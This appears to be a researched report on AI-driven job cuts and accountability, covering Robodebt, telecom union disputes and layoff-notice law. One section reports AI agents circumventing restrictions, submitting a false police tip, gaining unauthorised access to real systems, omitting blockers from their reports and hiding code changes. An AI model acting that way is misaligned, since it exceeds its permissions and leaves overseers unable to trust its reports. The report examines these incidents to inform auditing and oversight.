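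The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, a public inquiry that reported in 2023, called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". The commission could compel ministers and officials to give evidence, and it traced what they had known, including a warning from government lawyers in 2014, before the scheme began. It referred some individuals to other authorities for possible action. In both Australia and Michigan, people inside the government had objected before the system stopped. Australia's inquiry came only after the damage, but it gave the public a much fuller account of individual responsibility than Michigan's lawsuits did.

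These cases involve public agencies using fixed rules, so they are imperfect precedents for a private insurer using AI. A government can seize a tax refund, and it owes people constitutional rights that a company does not. But an insurer's customer could easily also face a helpline that cannot change a decision and an executive who does not know about it.

### Errors that AI agents leave unreported

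AI agents can also affect people who have no dealings with the employer. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, published by Anthropic in October 2026, reports that its Claude models took unintended actions on real websites during tests and internal work, in most cases by working around a restriction when they should have stopped. In July one model submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable", according to Fortune. The harm was slight because the site had marked the tip as spam. But a private company's logs are little help to outsiders until the company examines them and discloses what it finds.

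Anthropic had already disclosed more serious incidents. In Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026), the company said its models had gained unauthorised access to real systems because a misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet. This was another handoff, this time between two organisations. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reported that by September Anthropic had scanned 481 million transcripts and found four such incidents, all in tests built by the same partner.

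No employer could run a search on that scale on human work, which would mean reconstructing hundreds of millions of working sessions. This supports the argument in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) that AI systems can make work easier to audit, because they produce extensive logs and an employer can monitor them continuously. The paper adds that more capable systems may also make fewer errors. But somebody still has to search the logs for the right thing. Michigan had records showing that its findings were wrong, and it kept issuing them for nearly two years.

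Tracing a mistake is harder if the system's own reports leave out what went wrong. In *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026), OpenAI reported that its new models took fewer improper actions than their predecessor in simulated workplace tasks. In two tests, though, they more often failed to mention something that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. Extra instructions in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, substantially reduced these omissions. Researchers at Anthropic have also published case studies of agents altering records and hiding a code change. These cases do not show how often agents do this in ordinary use.

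Omissions of this kind would make the calculations for the invented office unreliable. Suppose the system drafts a refusal without opening the claimant's medical report and does not mention this in the draft. A clerk with 12 minutes might notice that the report is missing from the reasoning, but one with 72 seconds probably would not. A program that selects risky drafts by looking for reported problems would also miss it. The employer would do better to compare the draft with an independent record of which files the system opened.

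### What changes when the system decides

Wray-Bliss and Willmott's claim that people are held accountable by those above them applies readily to a clerk who approves AI drafts. She answers to her manager for errors she had almost no time to find, while the manager who set her quota may never see the cases. *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (2026) argues that a person can remain formally responsible for a decision even when an AI system has shaped their attention, confidence and judgement.

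*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* describes a stricter standard, under which a system's behaviour must be traceable to someone who understood it and could influence it. A clerk approving 400 drafts a day would meet neither condition. Michigan's director could influence the system but, by her own account, did not understand it. Singleton did not know the error rate and could not stop the collections.

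The critics' argument needs to change where no worker makes the decision. Wray-Bliss and Willmott were concerned with how managers held employees to account, but better relations between managers and staff will not help a claimant whose case no employee handles. *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* therefore asks whether the person subject to a decision can understand it, question it and influence it. A company could meet that test with very few staff if they had time for complaints and the authority to reverse decisions, and could fail it with a large staff who were unable to transfer a call.

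The way organisations explain decisions also has to change. Lawyers could point to the rule in MiDAS that turned an unreturned questionnaire into a finding of fraud. There is no such rule to find in a language model, and the model's own explanation of a decision may leave out what mattered. The organisation would need to keep a record of the information the system received, the version in use and the actions it took, and then show that the decision was right on the facts.

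The prediction that responsibility will become harder to place is only partly right. In Michigan, it was easy to find out who was in charge but very hard to get a decision corrected or hold an individual official accountable. A better prediction for AI deployments is that formal responsibility will move up to a few executives, while the people whom customers can reach lose the power to correct mistakes. Michigan and Robodebt are well documented, but they came to public attention because they failed, so they cannot show how often this happens.

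To find out whether replacing staff with AI affects the error rate, researchers could take a random sample of decisions from before and after the replacement and have experienced people decide the cases again without seeing the original result. They would need nearly 4,000 decisions from each period for an 80% chance of detecting a difference between error rates of 2% and 3%. They could also plant known errors among the drafts to see how many the remaining staff catch at their normal speed.

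For each real error, the researchers would record who discovered it, how long the correction took, and whether the first person the claimant reached could reverse the decision. They would also compare offices that cut staff with offices that adopted AI without cuts, to see how much of any change was due to the cuts. If claimants got errors corrected as quickly after the cuts as before, and by someone they could name, the critics would be wrong about accountability even if the system made many mistakes. The researchers could not rely on complaints to find the errors, because some people never complain in time. Teddy Broe, the second plaintiff in the Michigan case, missed the deadline to protest a demand that grew to more than $8,000. He said he had never received the agency's messages.

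## How the job cuts have been contested, and with what result

People who object to job cuts can use union contracts, the law, publicity, customers' choices or votes. Opponents of re-engineering tried all five, and opponents of AI job cuts are now doing the same. A challenge counts as successful here only if it reduced the cuts or placed a binding limit on the employer. The best-documented successes came from unions, which generally gained more say over how the remaining work was managed than over the number of jobs cut.

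### Partnership at the telephone companies

The most detailed history of resistance in the re-engineering years is *Resistance in the Digital Workplace* (Goldman, 2021), a University of Maryland doctoral dissertation that follows customer service staff in the telephone call centres of AT&T and Bell Atlantic from 1965 to 2005. Goldman worked in the research department of their union, the CWA, from 1992 to 2020 and eventually ran the department. For the years after 1984 she relied almost entirely on union records and interviews, because Bell Atlantic kept no archive and AT&T refused to let her use its employment data. She interviewed 25 former service representatives and union leaders but only five former managers. Her account is therefore stronger on what the union wanted and what it got in writing than on why executives made their decisions.

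A 25-day strike in 1986 did not stop the job cuts that followed the break-up of AT&T's monopoly. In 1992 the union tried to save jobs by joining in the redesign of the work. An agreement with AT&T, called Workplace of the Future, gave the union seats on committees in the workplace, in each business unit and at the top of the company. The agreement stated that it was "not the Company's intention" for employees to suffer from innovations based on their own ideas, which is much weaker than a promise that they would not.

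The partnership worked well in the division that served business customers, who had previously had to call different people about voice service, data service and bills. Joint teams of managers and union members combined the work into a single job, much like Hammer's case manager, and AT&T paid it at the rate of the best-paid existing job in the organisation. Staff who moved up from the billing offices got raises of 9.7% or 18.6%, depending on their old job, and the number of union jobs grew.

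This is good evidence that a company could redesign a process around one person without making that person cheaper to employ. AT&T also had commercial reasons to be generous. Business customers brought in about half its revenue, and the new staff took over tasks that had been taking up 36% of its highly paid sales teams' time.

The partnership did not protect jobs elsewhere in the company. Goldman reports that AT&T cut 36,000 union jobs between 1995 and 1999 and fought to keep the union out of its growing wireless and cable businesses. The union withdrew from the programme in 1999. Four years earlier, Laura Unger, who led a union local in New York, had warned that the programme could become "an illusion of inclusion".

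Bell Atlantic's joint effort ended sooner. In 1993 Bruce Gordon, the vice president in charge of residential customers, set up 15 joint teams with more than 130 members to redesign call-centre work. He had no written agreement with the union, and its members depended on managers for information. In August 1994 the company announced 5,600 job cuts, and by October the teams had stopped meeting. When 1,200 technicians wore T-shirts to work declaring that they would not be "roadkill on the information highway", Bell Atlantic suspended them all.

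Call-centre staff at US West, another regional telephone company, sent a new vice president a bouquet of black balloons to protest against "sweatshop" conditions, and she invited them to help redesign the work. Before they took part, the union got her to sign a memorandum that ruled out layoffs and downgrades. The joint teams reduced uncollected bills by $20 million, and the division added 250 positions in 1992. Even so, Goldman counts this among the projects that faltered once executives gave priority to re-engineering through job cuts.

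These cases show the limits of the advice to involve staff in redesigning work. Participation produced better jobs in some workplaces, and the union's ideas from Bell Atlantic reappeared in later bargaining. But participation gave staff no power over executives, often in another part of the company, who decided to shrink the workforce.

### The strike of 2000

Bell Atlantic became Verizon in 2000, and that August 87,000 of its workers went on strike. Call-centre staff were about a quarter of the union workforce on the east coast, and their main complaint was that earlier downsizing had left too few of them. One union local in New Jersey had shrunk from 1,300 representatives to 970 in two years. Managers made up the difference with compulsory overtime, higher sales quotas and closer monitoring, so people left. In the Mid-Atlantic region, only 19% of recruits were still in the job after a year.

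The strike lasted 18 days. Goldman compares the union's demands with the settlement:

| Issue | What call-centre staff wanted | What they got |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | No secret monitoring | Advance notice, and a limit of 20 to 40 sessions a year depending on performance |
| Time off the phones to finish paperwork | A guaranteed period every day | 30 minutes a day, except on busy Mondays |
| Overtime | Protection from compulsory overtime | Limits on it |
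| Outsourced work | Its return to union staff | The return of disconnection orders, and a leading role in selling high-speed internet |
| Call-distribution software | Influence over how managers used it | Nothing |

The strike was a success because these limits were binding, and some of them required Verizon to keep more staff than it otherwise would have. When representatives spend half an hour a day off the phones, the company needs more of them to answer the same number of calls. Verizon also dropped a plan to send calls across state lines, which the union feared would cause small offices to close.

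Call-centre staff could not have won this alone. Technicians struck alongside them, the union still dominated Verizon's main business, and the newly merged company wanted to protect its public image. Verizon gave way on internet sales only when it was clear the strike would not end otherwise.

The gains lasted only as long as the jobs they covered. Verizon had also agreed not to oppose union organising at its wireless subsidiary but refused to comply, and the wireless business grew without a union. By 2021 the CWA represented about 1,500 call-centre workers at Verizon, compared with roughly 17,000 union call-centre workers in 2000. AT&T honoured its own agreement on wireless organising, but it closed 44 union call centres in about a decade and sent much of the work to contractors abroad, some of whom paid less than $2 an hour.

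### Contracts that mention AI

Hollywood's writers and actors bargained over AI before studios had used it to replace many of them. In 2023 the writers struck for 148 days and the actors for 118. The writers' new contract barred studios from requiring them to use AI or treating its output as a writer's work. It also required studios to tell writers when material they were given came from AI. The actors won the right to consent and be paid when a studio makes a digital replica of them.

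These terms protect credit, consent and pay. They make it harder to replace a particular writer or actor with software, but they do not stop a studio from commissioning fewer programmes or hiring fewer people for each one. They ran for only three years, so the unions had to negotiate again in 2026.

Video-game performers' 2024–25 strike ended with a contract that lets them suspend consent to new material from their digital replicas during a strike. Without that right, a company could keep using the replicas of striking performers. Telephone workers in 2000 did not need such a clause, because a call centre could not run on recordings of its staff. An insurer whose AI system was trained on its clerks' past decisions may be able to keep settling claims during a strike, so clerks who want to bargain over AI have a reason to do it early.

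Journalists at the news agency Reuters voted overwhelmingly in November 2026 to authorise a strike, after a year of negotiations. Lindsay (2026), in *Reuters Union Averts Strike With Tentative Contract Touting 12% Wage Lift*, reports that they reached a provisional deal in December that includes AI "guardrails". How much such terms protect journalists depends on their wording, because a duty to tell them about a new system would restrict their employer far less than a ban on dismissing them because of it.

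### Verizon's union and non-union staff

Verizon is a useful case for thinking about AI job cuts because it has a large unionized workforce and a larger non-union one. Dan Schulman became chief executive in October 2025 and announced more than 13,000 job cuts the following month. The Associated Press reported that the cuts amounted to about 20% of the company's management workforce, which has no union. In a memo to staff, Schulman blamed a cost structure that limited what Verizon could invest.

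Verizon said AI had not caused the layoffs, according to Parameter, a financial news site. The denial is plausible because the company had lost customers for months and had reason to save money. Verizon also set up a $20 million fund, about $1,500 for each job cut, to help departing workers find work and learn skills for the AI era.

The unions were negotiating with Verizon in the same period, and in March 2026 their members ratified an extension of their contracts to August 2030, according to CWA District 1's *2026 Contract Extension Between CWA and Verizon* (2026). Pay will rise by 17.62% over that time. CWA District 2-13's *Summary of Tentative Agreement* (2026) lists at least 1,130 new hires in the Mid-Atlantic states, including 280 in call centres. The agreement for New York and New England requires another 1,180, also including 280 in call centres.

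The extension contains no new terms on AI. *Verizon Tentative Agreement* (Trainor, 2026), a letter to members from the CWA's vice president for the region, attributes this to the bargaining committee's view that existing contracts already gave "adequate protections". The committee listed a plan that governs workforce reductions, a requirement that Verizon give notice of major technological change, an agreement on how many calls go to union staff, and the right to demand bargaining over changes in working conditions.

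Verizon's agreement on calls shows how a rule against outsourcing might fail against AI. By 2029, union staff in the Mid-Atlantic sales and service centres will be entitled to 73% of calls, which limits the share Verizon can send to contractors. But if AI answered half of all calls before they reached anyone, and those calls did not count towards the total, union staff would handle about 37 of every 100 calls customers make instead of 73. Verizon would still be complying with the agreement.

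The hiring guarantees are firmer because they commit to a specific number of hires. But Verizon's promise to hire 280 people does not set a minimum size for its workforce, which would still shrink if more than 280 other employees retired or resigned.

The union also judged that it could not win more by striking, although it had much the same legal right to strike as in 2016. That year, a strike by nearly 40,000 Verizon workers lasted almost seven weeks and produced 1,400 new jobs and pay rises of more than 10%, according to Reuters (2016). It also won limits on call-centre outsourcing, in return for letting Verizon route calls over a wider area. The US labour secretary had hosted talks in his office. Trainor told members that in 2026 they had no support from the federal government, a "gutted" National Labor Relations Board (the agency that enforces American labour law) and an unstable economy.

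The contract may well have helped save union members from the cuts of November 2025, since Verizon would have had to follow the contract's rules on workforce reductions. But Schulman was also trying to dismantle a bureaucracy in which some decisions needed 35 signatures, according to *Inside Dan Schulman’s war on the old Verizon* (Umoh, 2026). A chief executive with that aim would have cut managers first whether or not the technicians had a union.

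The next round of cuts shows how easily job losses can be attributed to AI. In July 2026, *Verizon cuts 3,000 retail jobs as AI replaces customer service* (Stan, 2026) linked the cuts to AI in its headline, but the cuts it describes came from Verizon's transfer of 274 stores to independent operators. A company spokesperson expected many of the staff to keep their jobs under the new owners. *Verizon is cutting jobs and selling hundreds of stores* (McNeal, 2026) divides the total into about 2,500 shop jobs and 500 corporate ones. Shop assistants who stay on with a new owner no longer work for Verizon and may have lost some pay and benefits, but AI has not taken over their work.

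AI is more clearly part of Verizon's future plans. In November Fortune reported that Schulman expects AI to automate much of the company's customer service, though he also expects to bring some jobs back to the United States. If he automates this work soon, the contract will still have more than three years to run, and the change will test how well the union's rights to notice and bargaining protect jobs. Managers could meet a duty to give notice by holding a meeting to explain a decision they had already made, even if this saved no jobs.

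### Commonwealth Bank's call volumes

The clearest reversal of an AI job cut so far was at the Commonwealth Bank, Australia's largest lender. In July 2025 the bank announced that it would cut 45 customer service jobs because a new AI "voice bot" was answering calls. On 21 August it withdrew the decision and apologised.

The bank and the Finance Sector Union disagreed about how many calls the bank was receiving. Bloomberg's *Commonwealth Bank Reverses Job Cuts Decision Over AI Chatbots* reports that the bank said the bot had reduced calls by 2,000 a week. Union members replied that calls were rising. According to the union's own account, *WIN*, they cited as evidence that the bank was offering staff overtime and telling team leaders to answer phones. The bank would not release its figures, so the union took it to the Fair Work Commission, Australia's workplace tribunal.

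Both accounts of the calls could have been accurate. If the bot took 2,000 calls a week but total calls grew by more than that, the bank would have needed more staff, though fewer than without the bot.

Even the bank's own figure seems too small for the cut. For 45 full-time employees, 2,000 calls a week is about nine each per day, which would mean spending most of an hour on each call. If a typical employee took 40 calls a day, the bot would have replaced about ten people. The bank may have had other savings in mind, but anyone who knew the number of calls could have seen that the calls alone did not justify 45 redundancies.

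Under Australia's Fair Work Act, a redundancy is genuine only if the employer no longer needs anyone to do the job and has met any duty to consult in the relevant award or agreement. The union could therefore use the number of calls as evidence that the cut was unlawful as well as unwise. In a statement quoted in HRD's *CBA reverses AI-triggered employee layoffs*, the bank conceded that it had not considered "all relevant business considerations" and that its error "meant the roles were not redundant".

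American employers generally do not have to show that a job has disappeared before dismissing someone. Even if non-union employees at Verizon had equally good evidence that their work still needed doing, they would have had no tribunal to take it to.

The victory was narrow, since the bank's admission covered only 45 of the 90 planned job cuts reported in Broker Daily's *CBA backs down on AI-induced job cuts* (2025). The bank accepted no lasting limit on its use of AI, and it could make the same cut later if the bot takes enough calls. The union said the affected employees had already suffered harm. Information Age says the reversal followed weeks of pressure from the bank's workers, so embarrassment may also have contributed. But the bank had to back down because its factual claim was wrong, and its employees were in a position to know that.

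### Managers, the press and customers

Middle managers turned against re-engineering in large numbers. In strategy+business, Kleiner describes a "ferocious" backlash and writes that Hammer became an unwilling symbol of downsizing. The article mentions no managers who got their jobs back. Re-engineering's founders apologised, and the word became an embarrassment.

Companies went on redesigning their processes without calling it "re-engineering". Around 2000, strategy+business reported signs of a revival, as companies that wanted to sell over the internet found that their supply chains could not cope. Managers again asked for a "blank sheet of paper", now for processes that ran between companies as well as within them. Schulman's attack on Verizon's 35 signatures would have fitted into Hammer's book. If critics make "AI layoffs" disreputable, employers may similarly announce restructuring or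 simplification instead, which would make the cuts harder to count but no less common.

Managers did not always side with the workers below them, and some who suffered from re-engineering had helped to block an alternative to it. At AT&T, many managers resisted sharing decisions with the union. At Bell Atlantic, managers left the joint teams and opposed many of their recommendations.

Two disputes at Bell Atlantic allow a rough comparison between publicity and a strike. When their contract expired in August 1995, CWA members stayed at work while the union campaigned through rallies, advertising and appeals to shareholders and elected officials. It reached an agreement five and a half months later. Goldman reports gains in pay, pensions and access to jobs in new lines of business, but no relief for the call centres. The call centres got relief only after the strike of 2000. By then, staff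 shortages were worse and the company had just completed a merger, so the strike may not explain the whole difference.

The union also warned investors that overworked representatives would drive customers away. One local president wrote in 2000 that Bell Atlantic would lose "millions and millions of dollars" as experienced staff left. This was a sensible argument to put to shareholders, and UPS had changed course in the 1990s for a similar reason. But customers may not notice a job cut, or may care more about price.

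Verizon has not so far lost customers overall after dismissing 13,000 people. Umoh reports that it gained a net 406,000 phone lines in the third quarter of 2026, up from 44,000 a year earlier. This was its best third quarter in five years, but Verizon was also changing its prices and promotions, so the figures do not show that the layoffs improved its service. Customers are a stronger check on job cuts when they deal directly with the employees who are leaving and can easily switch to another company, as UPS's could. But someone whose insurer has wrongly refused a claim cannot take that claim to a competitor.

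### The elections of 1996 and 2026

In January 1996 AT&T announced that it would eliminate 40,000 jobs as it split into three companies. The announcement came just before the presidential primaries and made layoffs a national issue. *Newsweek* put AT&T's chief executive and others on its cover under the words "Corporate Killers". Pat Buchanan, who attacked corporate layoffs and free trade, won the Republican primary in New Hampshire.

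Voters then had little effect on the cuts. Buchanan lost the nomination, and Congress passed no law restricting layoffs. Goldman says AT&T eliminated 36,000 union jobs between 1995 and 1999. That figure is not directly comparable with the announced 40,000, which also included managers, but with losses that large, it seems unlikely that public anger made the company relent. The cuts followed AT&T's decision to break itself up, so re-engineering was at most one of their causes, though the public could be angry about the cuts without distinguishing between the causes.

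In the US midterm elections of November 2026, candidates of both parties campaigned on AI job losses, electricity bills blamed on data centres, and children's use of chatbots, according to the law firm WilmerHale in *The 2026 Midterms and AI*. Democrats won both houses of Congress by wide margins. The news site Transformer, in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, judged that AI had not decided many votes outside some local races and ballot measures. But it thought strong AI legislation had become much more likely, although President Trump would have to sign it.

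A candidate who campaigns on AI job losses and wins may have won for other reasons, and no one has yet regained a job because of such a win. The new Congress takes office in January 2027. Legislation could also regulate dangerous AI models without making it harder for employers to dismiss people. The precedent of 1996 gives workers a reason to judge a bill by what it would require employers to do rather than by how often its sponsors mention jobs.

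### Whether existing rights explain the results

The cases so far give some support to the idea that opposition succeeds mainly where workers already have enforceable rights. The Commonwealth Bank's employees had a legal test for redundancy and a tribunal, and Verizon's strikers had a union and a contract to renegotiate. Middle managers in the 1990s and Verizon's non-union staff in 2025 had neither set of protections, and there is no sign that their objections reversed the cuts.

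Rights alone did not protect workers' jobs, however. AT&T and Bell Atlantic dealt with the same union, yet Bell Atlantic's staff kept the new internet sales work while AT&T's largely failed to stop outsourcing. Goldman attributes much of this difference to competition, which reached AT&T's long-distance business years before it reached local telephone service. She found that call-centre staff did best when they sold valuable products, when regulation protected the employer's market, when the employer was making money, and when most of the workforce belonged to the union and supported them. If she is right, workers are weakest when a struggling company uses AI to cut costs, which is also when they most need protection. A contract clause that forbids the layoff itself should depend less on these conditions. One such clause at NYNEX, which Bell Atlantic later absorbed, led to an arbitration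 in 2003.

Successful challenges are also more likely than failed ones to become known. The Finance Sector Union put "WIN" at the top of its announcement, and a union that loses has less reason to publicise the result. If a non-union employee complains to a manager and leaves with a settlement, there may be no public record. Suppose workers challenge 100 job cuts and reverse ten of them. If the press reports eight of the ten successes but only nine of the 90 failures, a reader will find eight successes in 17 cases and conclude that nearly half of all challenges succeed, when only one in ten does.

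This bias affects the hypothesis as well as the success rate, because successes are easier to find when the workers had rights. Unions have press officers and tribunals publish documents, but a company that quietly drops a plan because its engineers threaten to resign will not appear in any list of disputes.

Comparisons between countries avoid some of these problems. Goldman describes a survey of call centres in 17 countries in the early 2000s, which found that call centres in countries with strong labour institutions tended to have better jobs and lower staff turnover. Unions represented workers at 71% of the call centres surveyed in those countries, compared with 22% in countries such as the United States and Britain. Virginia Doellgast's study of telecommunications call centres in Germany and the United States found that German staff generally earned more and had more control over their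 work, which she attributed to their rights to take part in management decisions. But unions in both countries struggled to prevent outsourcing, so strong rights seem to have improved jobs more reliably than they kept them in the company.

A better test for AI would start with job cuts rather than disputes, so that it included cuts nobody challenged. Workers without rights may not think a challenge is worth trying. Researchers could list every AI-attributed cut of more than, say, 50 jobs over a year, and record at the time whether the workers had a contract that limited layoffs, a legal right to consultation, both or neither. After two years, they would check how many jobs the employer had actually eliminated, how many workers it had rehired, and whether it had accepted any limit on the AI system.

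Even this would miss employers that never announced a cut because a contract or law deterred them. To account for them, researchers would need to study companies that introduced the same AI system for the same work in places with different rules, such as a bank with similar call centres in Australia and the United States. They would compare the number of employees in each place before and after the system was introduced, adjusting for the number of calls. If employment fell equally in both, workers' rights would have made little difference to the number of jobs, even if the Australian union had won many disputes.

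## Which safeguards have held when tested

An employer tests a safeguard by trying to do what it forbids. The best-documented test from the re-engineering years took place at NYNEX, the regional telephone company for New York and New England, where a union contract forbade some layoffs and allowed others. NYNEX's successor laid people off anyway, and an arbitrator made it take them back. Most of the protections governments are now writing for AI require less of employers, and few have been tested this way.

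### The NYNEX clause

In January 1994 NYNEX announced that it would eliminate 16,800 jobs by the end of 1996. Fagan (1994), in *Nynex to cut 16,800 jobs in next two years*, reported that the company blamed new technology and the opening of the telephone market to competitors, and expected to save $1.7 billion a year before tax. In March NYNEX reached an agreement with the CWA that allowed it to shrink its workforce but barred it from laying people off as a result of reorganising their work. Keefe and Batt considered the job protections the most far-reaching in the industry.

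The agreement distinguished between two reasons for having too many staff. Verizon, which later inherited the contract, described a "process change" as one the company itself initiated to improve efficiency, which fairly describes re-engineering. An "external event" was something significant outside the company that directly reduced the need for a large number of employees. NYNEX could lay people off after an external event but not because of a process change.

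Law Insider's *Common use of Force Adjustment Plan Clause in Contracts* reproduces the procedure. If the company had too many people in a job title in one area, it had to declare a surplus, give the union their names and state in writing which kind of cause was responsible. It then had to work through a series of steps until the surplus was gone:

1. Offer the affected employees vacancies elsewhere in the company.
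2. Offer them payments to leave, and accept volunteers in order of seniority.
3. Make the same offer to people in other jobs whom a surplus employee could replace.
4. Offer job sharing, in which volunteers worked at least 40% of full-time hours and kept their full medical benefits.
5. Dismiss temporary staff and take work back from contractors, so that surplus employees could do it.
6. Transfer the employees with the least seniority to other jobs.

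If a process change caused the surplus, the company could not lay people off and could transfer them only within a limited area. If an external event caused it, the company could also transfer people further away and, at least 45 days after declaring the surplus, lay off those who remained.

Suppose an insurer with the same clause has 100 claims clerks and installs an AI system that leaves enough work for 70. Ten clerks take vacancies in other departments and 12 accept payments to leave. Five agree to work 40% of their old hours, which removes the equivalent of three full-time jobs. The insurer moves another five into work that contractors had been doing. Its claims department has then shrunk by 30% without any layoffs.

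NYNEX relied mainly on the payments. It offered to add six years to both the age and the length of service used to calculate a worker's pension. Keefe and Batt give the expected cost as more than $2 billion, or $77,000 for each person who left. (These figures do not match for 16,800 people, since $77,000 each would come to about $1.3 billion.) In early 1998, CWA reported, Bell Atlantic, which had absorbed NYNEX, still had to make the offer to about 15,000 workers by August and feared a mass exodus of skilled staff. The company and CWA agreed to extend the programme, according to Verizon's *Bell Atlantic and CWA Reach Agreement on New Contracts*.

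### The arbitration of 2003

In December 2002 Verizon, formerly Bell Atlantic, laid off 2,312 people in New York. It blamed a weak economy, stronger competition, unfavorable regulatory decisions, and customers giving up landlines for wireless and broadband. The union had urged the company to get an arbitrator's ruling first. When Verizon went ahead, the union took the case to arbitration itself.

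PLANSPONSOR's *Arbitrator* (2003) reported on 11 July that the arbitrator, Shyam Das, had ruled that Verizon's reasons did not count as external events. Das found that the company had not identified discrete events that had reduced particular, identifiable work. His reasoning appears in Verizon's own statement, so the account does not depend on the union.

Verizon had to reinstate all 2,312 workers with back pay, minus the severance and unemployment benefits they had received, and return transferred workers to their former locations. Fox News' *Verizon Ordered to Rehire 2300 Workers* reports that the union put the cost at $100 million and that Verizon said it was less than a third of that. That is about $43,000 per worker by the union's estimate and less than $15,000 by Verizon's. Another 1,129 people Verizon had laid off in other states had cases pending. The company at first said it would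 wait for those rulings, but CWA's *Arbitration Win Means Jobs, Backpay for 3,400 at Verizon* reports that it then decided to apply the New York ruling to those workers as well.

The clause worked because Verizon had to name an event and prove to someone outside the company which work had disappeared because of it. A general account of hard times was not enough. An insurer that dismissed clerks because "AI is transforming the industry" would lose by the same standard. The insurer also chooses to install an AI system, so the installation is a process change under almost any reading of the clause.

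An employer would have a better case if its customers replaced its product with AI, as IBM's customers replaced mainframes with personal computers. The arbitrator Das rejected a similar argument about customers switching to wireless. Another arbitrator might accept one from a company that could link the lost sales to specific jobs.

### What the clause did not stop

The clause protected people from layoffs, but Verizon could still lawfully cut jobs by paying people to leave and not replacing them. CWA's *Communications Workers of America Hails Ruling that Backs Job Security Pact* states that Verizon had eliminated some 17,000 union jobs in its eastern states in the two years before the ruling. That was seven times the number the New York award restored. In a later round, Verizon declared about 12,000 eastern workers surplus. CWA reports that talks stalled because the company refused to follow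 the contract's limits on outside contractors. The company eventually gave way, and the union agreed to a larger one-time payment for people who left.

The clause never covered managers. Keefe and Batt record that in 1991 and 1992, before it existed, NYNEX laid off about 3,400 managers, while 7,300 other employees left voluntarily with enhanced early retirement. The new agreement made this difference in treatment contractual.

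The ruling came three weeks before Verizon's contracts expired, and the company had been campaigning publicly for weaker job protections. Larry Mancino, the union vice president for the Northeast, said his life would be "in jeopardy" if he gave up the existing wording, Fox News reported. The two sides compromised, and Verizon announced that existing workers would keep their protection but people hired after the new contract took effect would not have it. Nine years later, Associated Press' *Verizon, unions reach tentative contract* (2012) reported that the ban on layoffs still covered those hired before 2003.

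This compromise protected everyone who could vote on it, but the clause would cover fewer people each year as older workers retired, until it covered no one. A similar bargain over AI would leave out new recruits, and the payroll evidence suggests that young people in exposed occupations are already the ones doing worse.

Exact wording has helped Verizon too. In 2011 it told the union it would lay off certain employees in New York City, presumably ones the ban did not cover. The union argued that the company had to start with the newest employees in that job title across the whole multistate bargaining unit, while Verizon wanted to choose only from the affected work group. The arbitrator, Jack Tillem, found the contract unambiguous and sided with Verizon, according to Arbitration Matters' *Award in Verizon Layoff Arbitration* (2011). The union has nevertheless kept the procedure for handling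 surplus employees in its contract, which now runs to 2030.

### US West's job design team

US West tried a different safeguard by letting call-centre staff help redesign their own work under its written promise of no layoffs or downgrades. *Pulling Together for Productivity*, the Office of Technology Assessment's 1993 report to the US Congress, describes what the joint teams then did.

One team noticed that US West was sending customers 565,000 notices a month threatening disconnection, but disconnecting only 37,000. It guessed that the notices were crossing with payments in the post. When the company waited nine days longer before sending them in one region, it sent 30% fewer. The share of calls from customers saying they had already posted a payment fell from 40% to 21%. The people who answered those calls were well placed to spot the error, and an office that had replaced them with software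 might have kept sending the notices.

Another case, at US West, resembles current disputes about AI. The company had bought a program to check new customers' credit, and the first version did not let staff override its ratings. The company and the union gave a joint Job Design Team the final decision on whether to adopt it, and a group of managers and union members ran trials. The developers then revised the program to inform staff's decisions instead of dictating them, and the team approved it for the whole company. The workers kept their discretion because they could have refused the software, which is more power than consultation usually gives.

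The Job Design Team also spent a year designing a broader job for call-centre staff. Each worker would choose which types of call to take, see in real time which calls were waiting, and handle sales, bills and simple repair tests. A prototype office with 56 workers opened in Phoenix in July 1993. The Office of Technology Assessment knew the company was also considering large regional centres and staff cuts, but judged "such a radical centralization and downsizing" unlikely.

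Senior executives had already found the full design too expensive. In September 1993, the month the report appeared, US West announced it would cut 9,000 jobs and move the work to a few large centres. Keefe and Batt write that the company halted the redesign and never implemented it.

Poor results do not explain this. Turnover among sales staff had fallen from 20.1% to 15% in a year, though the Office of Technology Assessment warned that downsizing had also left fewer jobs to transfer to. Elsewhere in the industry, Keefe and Batt report, self-managed teams of customer service staff sold 17% more a month than comparable groups under ordinary supervision. The vice president who signed US West's promise did so for one division, and she ranked below the executives who decided on the 9,000 cuts. The promise also guaranteed jobs only until January 1994. Participation can protect staff only if the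 promise binds the people who can close the department and lasts longer than the redesign.

### Notice and disclosure

American law protects workers from mass layoffs mainly by requiring employers to warn them. Under the federal Worker Adjustment and Retraining Notification (WARN) Act, employers with 100 or more workers must give 60 days' notice. The warning gives workers time to look for jobs and unions time to bargain, but the employer does not have to justify the cut.

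The US Government Accountability Office estimated in 2003 that the federal layoff-notice law applied to only about a quarter of the mass layoffs and plant closures of 2001. It also estimated that employers gave notice in about a third of the cases where the law did apply.

New York's rules are stricter and require 90 days' notice. A mass layoff there means 250 full-time employees, or 25 if they make up at least a third of the site (Gutstein and Uddin, 2025, *New York Amends WARN Act to Require Disclosure of AI Related Layoffs*). An employer with 1,000 people at one site could therefore dismiss 200 of them, spread across its departments, and leave any number of vacancies unfilled without meeting either test.

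In March 2025 New York became the first state to ask about AI on layoff notices. An employer must mark a box if "technological innovation or automation" contributed to the layoffs, and then name the technology. Bloomberg's *New York State Seeks Data on Layoffs Tied to AI* (2025) called the change minimal but symbolically significant. After about a year, National Law Review reports, more than 160 companies had filed notices and none had attributed layoffs to AI or automation. The companies included Amazon, Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley, all of which had discussed adopting AI tools, according to HR Grapevine's *NYC labor data reveals zero cases of AI-driven layoffs* (2026).

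Some of those companies may have answered truthfully. But it is surprising that none said technology had even contributed to their cuts, in a period when employers across the country were publicly blaming AI for tens of thousands of cuts. Executives have reasons to mention AI to investors but leave it off a government form, where the answer could attract regulators, reporters or lawsuits. An employer cutting jobs because of what AI might do later may also reasonably believe that no technology has contributed yet.

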